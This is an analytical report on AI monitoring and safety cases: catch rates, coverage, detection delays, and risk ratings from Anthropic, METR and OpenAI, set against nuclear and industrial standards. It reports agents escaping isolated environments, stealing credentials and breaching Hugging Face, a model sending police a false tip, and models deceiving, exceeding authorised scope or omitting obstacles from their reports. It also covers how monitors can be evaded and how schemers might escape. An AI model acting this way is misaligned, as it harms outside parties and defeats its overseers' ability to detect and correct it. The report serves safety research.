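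The Hugging Face incident shows how an accurate percentage for overall monitoring coverage can mislead. Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents' activity, but not the cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began. Those evaluations might have been a tiny share of all activity, but they involved models with reduced safeguards that were looking for security holes. For coverage figures to reflect risk, developers need to report them separately for each kind of use, as GovAI recommends.

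For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to more information than outsiders normally get. It examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used and monitored their agents between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR later summarised its findings on monitoring in qualitative terms, saying that the companies' systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and people could disable or fool them. Calculating a catch rate would also require a count of the misses.

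As part of the assessment, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by taking the place of an AI model, and got past them with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model that relies on written reasoning produces something similar to those notes, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to get past the monitors. Giving monitors access to a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than having them cover another few per cent of transcripts.

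METR's findings can't be used to rank the four companies. Participants could redact information or withdraw without any announcement, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Its main conclusion rests on a judgment that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company actively looking for one, rather than on a catch rate. That judgment offers reassurance about large operations, but much less about a single act of sabotage that gives nobody a reason to look.

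### Flags and human review

When harmful actions are rare, almost all flags are false alarms, even if the monitor is very good. Anthropic reported that one of its monitors, which receives only the model's own writing, flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic and 96% of the staged conversations selected for stealth. If one in every million responses were harmful, a monitor with these rates would flag about 12,000 responses per million and catch the harmful one 96% of the time. About one flag in 12,500 would be correct.

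In general, if b is the share of responses that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor flags and f its flag rate, the share of flags that are real is

b × r / f.

The next table keeps r at 96% and varies the other two numbers.

| Harmful responses | Real flags at a 1.2% flag rate | Real flags at a 0.12% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 12.5 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 1,250 |
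| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 125,000 |

Raising r from 96% to 100% would only change the share of flags that are real from one in 12,500 to one in 12,000. Cutting the flag rate to a tenth without losing real cases would make each flag ten times as likely to be real. The calculation is approximate because the 96% refers to whole conversations. With the 72% that Anthropic measured on single responses, about one flag in 16,700 would be real.

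Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 cases a week. If they picked flags at random and one in 12,500 was real, they would find a real one about once every five years on average. A second stage therefore has to discard nearly all the false alarms while keeping the real cases.

A filter that kept every real case would have to discard 99.6% of the flags to raise the proportion of real ones from one in 12,500 to one in 50. Anthropic reported that a filter for its other monitor discards 95% of flags. In the test described earlier, that filter kept four of five staged transcripts. If it kept 80% of real cases in general, each remaining flag would be 16 times as likely to be real as a flag before filtering. Anthropic then uses AI-written summaries to pick out about 30 cases a week from this monitor for a researcher, so much of the remaining sorting depends on the summaries.

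The filter's losses multiply with those from incomplete coverage and from the monitor's misses. If coverage is 80%, the monitor flags 90% of the attempts it sees, and the filter keeps 80% of real cases, only 58% of attempts reach a reviewer. If the company then raised the monitor's rate to 95% but tightened the filter so that it kept 70%, it would report a better monitor, but the share of attempts reaching a reviewer would fall to about 53%.

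Anthropic recorded two occasions on which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline didn't bring them to a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. That focus may be a sensible use of 50 reviews, though Anthropic would have liked to see these cases too. The pipeline did bring researchers several of the most serious dangerous actions during the model's deployment, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

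The number of reviews also limits how many attempts a developer can catch, however good the filter is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses Anthropic's later figures to estimate that its most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If one in a million contained an attempt, there would be 50 to 100 attempts a week, and 50 reviews might not cover them all even with perfect sorting. However, frequent attempts would be easier to discover. If each had only a 5% chance of being caught, independently of the others, the developer would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50. The limit is more worrying if a schemer makes only one attempt among 100 million transcripts, because the filter has to rank that transcript in the top 50.

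Much less is known about what happens once a case reaches a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its human review, and that OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Other industries routinely test comparable work. US airport security staff see fictitious weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the testers know.

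An AI company could similarly slip one staged attempt a week into its reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers recognised all 52 in a year, the company could claim with 95% confidence that they recognise at least 94% of attempts of that kind. The result might still be too optimistic, since people who suspect they are being tested tend to pay closer attention.

### Time to detection

The companies' reported detection times range from 15 minutes to about seven months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time from an action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. Detection time covers only the first two parts.

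| Incident | Start of the clock | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model reaches the internet during training | 15 minutes to a flag, 3 more to human review |
| OpenAI, July 2026, replayed later | Agents leave their isolated environment | About 30 minutes to an alert |
| OpenAI, July 2026, as it happened | Agents regain internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model sends police a false tip | About two months, including reporting |
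| Anthropic, April 2026 | A cybersecurity test affects an outside system | About three months |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | A cybersecurity test affects an outside system | About seven months |

In the September case, OpenAI stopped the training run 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing it, so almost 90% of the total delay came after detection. Halving the response time would have saved 75 minutes, compared with seven or eight minutes from halving the time to the first flag.

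The 30-minute figure comes from a replay because OpenAI was not running its monitors on the evaluations at the time. Business Today reports that the replayed alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says such an alert would have let its staff intervene "well before our models were able to access external services".

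The replay covers a single incident. While investigating it, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved, so the replay may overstate how quickly they would have noticed it the first time. But even if the alert had taken ten times as long, it would have come more than 25 hours before the breach. It is less certain that staff would have responded promptly, because the replay doesn't show what they would have done with the alert.

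In the OpenAI incident, an internal team noticed as early as late May that agents were communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how significant this was. The delay was 54 days if measured from the agents' first unintended internet access on 26 May to the security alert of 19 July, but far shorter if measured to when someone at OpenAI first saw worrying behaviour. A company should measure the delay until the information reaches someone with the authority to act, because an observation that nobody passes on has little value.

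Anthropic's long delays mostly involved incidents it found in later reviews. According to a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the April incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic found the January incident in August, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed. The false tip about unsolved murders went to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

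The harm in OpenAI's July incident came in steps. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They had taken production credentials by 12 July and gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. Detection on 9 July could have prevented all the later steps, and detection on 14 July only the last. Earlier detection was better throughout, but some days mattered much more than others, which fits a graded reading with uneven steps.

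The false tip was different because most of the harm was done once the model sent it. Offline monitoring could not have prevented that harm, whether detection took two minutes or two months. Preventing it would have required a safeguard that acted before the model sent the tip. Quick detection would still have been worthwhile, because it would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner and prevent repeats.

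A company's average detection time can also get worse when its monitoring improves. If a company has detected nine incidents within an hour each, and then searches its old logs and finds a tenth from seven months earlier, its average rises from an hour or less to about three weeks. Without that search, its average would have stayed lower, but it would have missed the tenth incident.

False alarms add to the delay. According to Diario TI, they prevent OpenAI from running round-the-clock alerts for all its workloads. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This limits the delay, but every false alarm that staff can't resolve in time interrupts useful work.

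Detection times measured in quiet weeks may be a poor guide to detection times in a crisis. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review 50 cases a week. Clearing the backlog at that pace would take almost two years, although reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency. Anthropic has reported that reviews almost always happen within a week of a transcript, but this is under its normal workload.

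A company that stages attempts can combine speed with the catch rate by reporting the share it catches within a given time. Suppose it catches 60 of 100 staged attempts within 15 minutes, 80 within a day and 90 within a week, and never catches the other ten. If the harm takes a day to complete, the relevant catch rate is 80%. If faster agents could do the same harm in 15 minutes, the rate would fall to 60% without any change in the monitoring.

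## How safety cases turn rates into a verdict

Deploying a model is a yes-or-no decision, but catch rates, coverage and detection times are matters of degree. A safety case uses these measurements to argue that an unacceptable outcome is unlikely enough for the developer to deploy the model.

### Putting a limit on the risk

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the probability that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

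P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

A developer can try to show that any of the three is low. To show that the first is low, it can argue that the model doesn't understand its situation or reason well enough to scheme. For the third, it can argue that the model is too weak to cause the outcome even if nobody tries to stop it, or that the safety measures would stop it. Catch rates matter mainly for this last argument, which the paper calls "harm control".

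For the middle factor, the developer could argue that tests would reveal a schemer before deployment, or that its training is unlikely to produce one. Balesni and colleagues use these only as supporting arguments, because they consider the science of alignment too immature to be the main basis for a safety case.

A developer that argues its model is too weak has to assume that the model didn't deliberately do badly on the tests, and one that relies on control has to assume that its red team attacked the safeguards about as well as a real schemer would. The safety case also has to cover the model's whole life, because a schemer could disable its safeguards or tamper with its successor's training data before release. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions they list.

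Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe from scheming. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that its model will scheme (the first two factors combined), the third factor can be at most 4%. If it thinks the chance is 2.5%, the third can be as high as 40%. A 10% chance of escape would be too high in the first case but acceptable in the second, even with the same safeguards. So the target for control depends partly on evidence about how likely the model is to scheme.

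The third factor is the risk over the model's whole life, not the miss rate for a single attempt.

Balesni and colleagues offer the formula mainly as a way to organise the reasoning. They expect that probabilities from current methods would be badly calibrated, and they don't think a safety case has to end in a number.

### Confidence in the argument

A developer's argument that a schemer has at most a 1% chance of escaping may itself be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, therefore separate the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. They compare the developer to a weather forecaster who claims that a day will be sunny, with 95% confidence in that claim because 19 out of 20 past predictions of sun were right.

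The developer can choose whether to include its uncertainty in the claim itself. It can claim that the model poses no risk at all, which is hard to be confident about, or make the weaker claim that the chance of a given amount of harm is below some percentage.

To act on a claim, the developer needs to combine the two numbers. Let c be its confidence that the argument holds, q the risk if it does and u the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

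c × q + (1 − c) × u.

The table assumes that the risk is 20% if the argument fails.

| Risk if the argument holds | Confidence in the argument | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1.95% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.3% |

Cutting the risk stated in the claim to a tenth of its value, perhaps with a much better monitor, lowers the overall risk by less than half. Raising confidence in the claim from 95% to 99% helps almost as much. The developer has to do both to get the overall risk well below 1%.

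High confidence is hard to reach because a safety case usually needs several things to be true at once. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks that had seven components. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.952. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only about 70%.

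Multiplying assumes that the components fail independently. Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component and works even if the failures are related. If a total doubt of 5% is split equally among seven components, each can have about 0.7%, so each again needs about 99.3% confidence. A full safety case would have many more components. With 70, each would need about 99.93%.

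Barrett and colleagues suggest that the requirement might be easier to meet if several arguments supported the same claim. Suppose a developer has two arguments, either of which would be enough. If their flaws are independent, the developer needs only about 78% confidence in each, because the chance that both fail is then about 5%. If each argument has seven components, the developer needs about 96.5% confidence in each component, instead of the 99.3% needed with a single argument.

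Arguments about scheming may not be very independent. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and that its safeguards would stop the model. If the model has hidden its abilities from testers, both arguments could fail. A developer that sees a 10% chance of both failing can't be more than 90% confident in its conclusion, however good the rest of the evidence is.

Many components have no track record on which to base confidence figures. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds, but they used AI models in place of the experts. Other people can repeat this more easily than they can reassemble a human panel, but they might repeat the same mistakes if the AI models share them. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards for car electronics and aircraft software,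 which set out how much safety work each level of risk calls for, so developers have to decide for themselves when they are confident enough.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to real models. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, and its misalignment analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model used only internally.

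Anthropic starts from the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards don't prevent. A computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model, and if it could plausibly affect what the model does. This definition covers more than attempts, since it includes secret planning even when the model's output looks harmless. Honest mistakes don't count.

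Anthropic first treats two categories of risk separately and argues that each is low. One is misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, and the other is harm that arises in some way other than the eight it examined. Those eight include sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping from the company's computers.

It then divides the remaining risk into three kinds. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear in so many kinds of situations that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is the chance of the misalignment, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent.

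| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated separately | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

thezvi accepts this split as an "accounting identity", true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. He also questions the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because the context that sets a model off might be its confidence that nobody is testing it. A patient schemer fits that description well.

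Catch rates mainly affect the last column, but the verbal ratings are too coarse to show most changes in catch rates. If better monitoring cut the share of harm that gets through from 10% to 5%, the expected harm from that kind of misalignment would halve, yet Anthropic could reasonably call the share "low" both before and after. Verbal ratings are also hard to multiply. The product of two "low" factors is one in 100 if "low" means one in 10, but one in a million if it means one in 1,000.

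### What the absence of evidence is worth

Many of these ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. Anthropic's tests indicate that the models are poor at reasoning without leaving visible traces, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave. If the models can't hide severe misalignment, the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen any is good evidence that there is none.

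A made-up calculation shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose Anthropic initially sees a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. It would notice nothing wrong with a severely misaligned model 5% of the time if the model can't hide its misalignment, and 95% of the time if it can. It would also notice nothing wrong with a well-aligned model.

| Confidence that the model can't hide | Chance of severe misalignment after seeing nothing |
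|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |

Lowering confidence from 100% to 90% almost triples the remaining risk. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

The same problem affects the share of harm that safeguards would prevent. Anthropic thinks it is "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees, because unknown misalignment has already escaped the company's notice, so the company is less likely to catch it later.

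Suppose half of all severely misaligned models are clumsy and half are stealthy. Testing exposes 99% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the stealthy ones, and monitoring during deployment would catch the same percentage of each type. Across all the models, monitoring would catch about 55%. But 99% of the models that get through testing are stealthy, so monitoring would catch only about 11% of those. A safety case should use the 11% figure, but a developer that measured its monitors on the original mixture of both types would use 55%.

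### The argument from repeated attempts

Anthropic uses catch rates most directly to argue that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment inside the company. For harm that it could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to act several times to cause the harm, and that many of these actions would be monitored. It also argues that it would probably detect at least one of them and would then probably be able to stop the harm.

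| Link | Relevant measure | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts several times | Number of attempts | No measured number |
| Many of the actions fall within monitored activity | Coverage | Descriptions and figures for parts of internal use |
| Anthropic detects at least one | Catch rate | Share of staged attempts that monitors flag |
| Anthropic stops the harm | Chance of an effective response in time | Delays in a few past incidents |

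Only the third link has a number from controlled tests, and that number measures flags rather than catches. The first link is especially hard to measure because testers who stage attempts choose how many to make. A developer that was 90% confident in each link, given the ones before it, would be only 66% confident in the whole chain. To be 95% confident in the whole chain, it would need to be about 98.7% confident in each link.

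The number of attempts a model needs also determines how much the catch rate matters. Suppose a company monitors 80% of activity and catches 72% of the attempts it monitors. If the model needs only one attempt, the company has a 58% chance of catching it (80% × 72%). If the model needs five attempts and they are independent, the chance of catching at least one rises to 98.6%.

If the company thinks there is a 70% chance that the model needs five attempts and a 30% chance that it needs one, its overall chance of catching the model is 86%. Raising the catch rate on monitored activity from 72% to 96% would increase the overall chance to 93%. But if the company kept the weaker monitor and found good evidence that the chance of needing five attempts was 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 95%. Studying how many steps a harmful plan takes could therefore strengthen the safety case more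 than a much better monitor would.

This reasoning works only for harm the company can reverse. If a model plants weaknesses in code, catching it the fifth time may help the company find the first four. The reasoning doesn't work for an escape, because with the same 58% chance of a catch and no other safeguard to stop it, the model has a 42% chance of escaping on its first attempt.

For this reason Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately. It argues that the main ones are a model copying itself out of the company and a lasting rogue deployment inside it, and that the company would probably prevent either from causing catastrophic harm. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop an escape, and sees no reason to presume that the consequences would be limited if Model 2 got out. Anthropic argues separately that models quietly putting less effort into safety research would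 probably not be catastrophic and could be detected.

thezvi has two further objections to the four-link argument. Anthropic already sees plenty of minor misbehaviour and keeps using its models, so a detected attempt will lead to a response only if it stands out from the rest. And in one set of evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which the company didn't notice until OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search its old logs. Those cases bear on coverage at least as much as on the monitors' accuracy, but the argument needs both.

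### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's earlier ratings were slightly more reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, the first *Risk Report* under the company's current safety policy gave almost the same rating for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's April update on Claude Mythos Preview also rated the risk as very low.

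In August, Anthropic's individual claims still indicated a very low risk from the pathways it had examined. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that the company rated the risk "low" instead of "very low" because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI had also weakened Anthropic's confidence in one supporting argument, that severe misalignment would be easy to spot.

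In the terms of Barrett and colleagues, Anthropic had lost some confidence in its argument without changing the claims much. Lower confidence alone can raise the overall risk substantially. In the earlier example, a developer that claimed a 1% risk with 95% confidence had an overall risk of 1.95%. If its confidence fell to 85%, the overall risk would rise to 3.85%, even if no monitor had become worse.

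thezvi agrees with the higher rating, and would have chosen it even if he had found all the claims convincing. He also notes that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total could not have been very low in any case.

A low risk rating doesn't settle whether to deploy. In February, Anthropic reported how much risk it added to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. It then concluded that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business let it do other useful things. The verdict depended on usefulness as well as safety, much like choosing a point on a safety-usefulness frontier. A company that expected less benefit from its own work could accept the same risk rating and reach the opposite decision.

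### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports, and has often accepted Anthropic's rating while criticising the argument for it. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed most about the tests for misalignment, which the model might have recognised as tests and which had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers don't have this kind of evidence when they first decide whether to release a model.

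*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's verdict on the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

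A rating that rests on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, because monitoring has to prevent a larger share of catastrophes as models improve. Suppose a scheming model would cause a catastrophe in 1% of deployments without monitoring, and monitoring prevents half of these. The risk is then 0.5%. If the next model would cause a catastrophe in 30% of deployments without monitoring, the same monitoring leaves a risk of 15%. Monitoring would have to prevent 98.3% of the catastrophes to bring the risk back to 0.5%.

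Doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk also makes a "low" rating weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods always produce a "low" rating when the risk is low. If they would also produce that rating 80% of the time when the risk is high, the outsider's estimate falls only to about 8%. If they would do so just 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 1%.

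The October review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

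METR has also examined how Anthropic handles the risk that AI will automate research and development. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February edition did not adequately support its "very low" rating. METR had much more access to internal data for the August edition. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

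These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger is. But they show how a small disagreement can matter more when risk is judged against a threshold than when it is judged on a scale. Two assessors with nearly identical risk estimates may disagree about whether the developer has to act if one estimate falls just above the threshold and the other just below it.

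A developer can also change a threshold, as Anthropic did in the August report when it revised its definition of the one for automated AI research. thezvi thinks the new wording is acceptable, but expects any leading company to change or get around a threshold that its model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even then, since the point of agreeing on them in advance is to guard against rationalisation under pressure to release.

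There may be a more basic obstacle to checking these verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying safety cases is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

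### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its results in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

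OpenAI applied a threshold and did not release the model because it narrowly missed. But the published accounts don't state the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model fell or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that the model was less likely than earlier ones to slack off on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. On a safety-usefulness graph, GPT-6.1 Astra might have scored higher than its predecessor on usefulness but lower on safety, so neither model would have dominated the other.

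The tests measured how the model behaved, so they provide evidence about the first two factors in the formula from Balesni and colleagues, but little about whether OpenAI's monitors would have caught a schemer. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But not releasing a model doesn't by itself limit its use inside the company, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely with internal use.

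A standard that compares a model with its predecessor may be easier to defend than one that requires a fixed score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about the tests they were taking. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so their test scores were too pessimistic. Models that scored better still tended to behave better in real use, which suggests that the tests were more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they would misbehave.

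A relative standard can loosen over time, however. If a developer allows each new model to misbehave up to 10% more often than the last, perhaps because its tests can't reliably detect a smaller difference, the rate of misbehavior could nearly double over seven generations without any model failing.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the model's problems and build later GPT-6 models on the same base, with further training to reward the right behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI evidently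 does not require a new model to match its predecessor on every test before release.

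## Which target values have been required or proposed

Anthropic published no numerical limit with its risk ratings, and OpenAI published none with its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Nuclear inspectors and the engineers who build industrial safety systems do work to numerical targets. AI researchers have given some numbers, but most are forecasts or examples.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Like a company monitoring an AI that may be scheming, it has to plan for an opponent who hides what it is doing. The agreement behind the inspections aims at "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection" but doesn't define its key terms. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*,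 an advisory group of technical experts considered for several years how to quantify this aim and settled on four measures: the amount of material that matters, how soon inspectors should notice a loss, the probability that they notice it, and the probability of a false alarm.

The quantity and time goals for IAEA safeguards depend largely on what it takes to make a bomb. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material a country would need for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The time goals depend on how quickly somebody could turn that amount into a weapon, as Patrick Roberts explains in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*.

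The false alarm and detection probabilities are more a matter of judgement. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) gives the false alarm rate as 5%, citing the IAEA's glossary. It lists this figure alongside rules that keep inspections to the minimum and forbid tests that would delay a plant's normal operation. The detection probability most often quoted for weapons-usable material is about 90%.

Meeting both targets is much harder than meeting either alone. A plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium might measure it with a standard error of 1%, or 10 kg. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors could raise an alarm only when more than about 16 kg seemed to be missing, and they would detect a real loss of 8 kg only 20% of the time. They could reach 90% detection by lowering the alarm level, but they would then raise an alarm 68% of the time when nothing was missing. To meet both targets, they would have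 to cut the standard error to about 2.7 kg.

AI developers also need a pair of targets, because a monitor that flags everything would meet any target for flagging attempts. But they could not simply copy the 5%, because a company whose monitor flagged 5% of a million transcripts a week would have 50,000 flags to investigate.

Inspectors also check samples of stored material. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* states that the aim of a sampling plan is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity with a required probability. If a store has 100 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, anyone who wants 8 kg has to take material from at least eight of them. If eight have been emptied, inspectors who open 25 containers at random have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

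This reasoning partly applies to an opponent that chooses when to act. Because the inspectors choose at random, no container is safer to empty than any other. Anthropic's random sampling of its agents' steps works the same way. If a monitor reads a random quarter of a model's actions and recognises every harmful one it reads, it has a 90% chance of catching a plan that takes eight actions.

But the inspectors have two advantages over AI developers. They know that nobody can make a bomb from one container, whereas nobody has established how few actions an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. If one action is enough, the same monitor has only a 25% chance of catching it. Inspectors can also weigh a container, while an AI monitor may have blind spots that random selection does not remove.

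The IAEA doesn't fully meet its own goals either. Roberts writes that it lacks the resources to meet the time goals at every facility, and that the calculations cover hundreds of facilities with very low risk. AI companies have a similar problem if they hold every use of their models to one standard, because a coding assistant with no internet access is much less dangerous than an agent that controls a data centre.

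### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems often use IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems. It defines four safety integrity levels by a system's probability of failure on demand, which is equivalent to a miss rate.

| Level | Failures on demand | Equivalent catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
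| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

A 1% miss rate is on the border between levels 1 and 2. The Anthropic monitor that flagged 96% of the conversations selected for stealth would reach level 1 if every flag led to a catch. Its 72% score on single responses would not reach any level.

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the accident they want to prevent. If pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once every 10 years, and the operator will accept one explosion every 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 500, which requires level 2. A plant with a milder hazard, or with other protection already in place, could use a lower level, so the standard has no single failure rate that counts as safe.

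These levels apply to systems that have to act no more than about once a year. For busier systems, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 allows at most about one failure every 11 years. If a model made 100 attempts a year, a monitor with a 1% miss rate would miss one a year on average, about 11 times the level 1 limit. So the same monitor can be at the top of level 1 or well below it, depending on how often the model makes an attempt.

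AI developers can copy the method of working backwards, but they can't assume that attempts come at random. A shutdown system that is out of order for 1% of the year fails on about 1% of random demands, because when a tank overheats doesn't depend on whether the system is working. If a monitor were down for 1% of the year, a scheming model that knew when could make all its attempts then. Against such a model, the developer has to know the catch rate at the worst moment the model can recognise.

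### Numbers from AI researchers

Shlegeris gives 2% as an illustrative limit on catastrophic risk in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*. He imagines a regulator that requires a safety case for every new deployment. The developer would describe how it plans to use the model and argue that the total catastrophic risk from the deployment is below 2%, "or whatever number you think is plausible". The 2% applies to one deployment and already allows for the chance that the model isn't scheming. It also assumes that the developer follows its plan, which would include a promise to stop using the model if the developer found strong evidence of scheming.

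Shlegeris expects the real risk to be much higher. In his Redwood Research post on efficient trade-offs, he predicts that AI companies will impose an AI takeover risk of around 10% or 20% per year. He thinks such levels would seem "totally insane" to potential regulators.

The 2% and the 10% to 20% are closer than they look, because the 2% limit applies to each deployment while Shlegeris's figure covers many. Five independent deployments with a 2% risk each have a combined risk of 9.6%, and 11 have a combined risk of about 20%. If several companies each released a few dangerous models a year, the world could reach the level Shlegeris fears even though every deployment met the 2% limit. A regulator that cared about the yearly total would have to limit the number of deployments as well, or tighten the limit for each.

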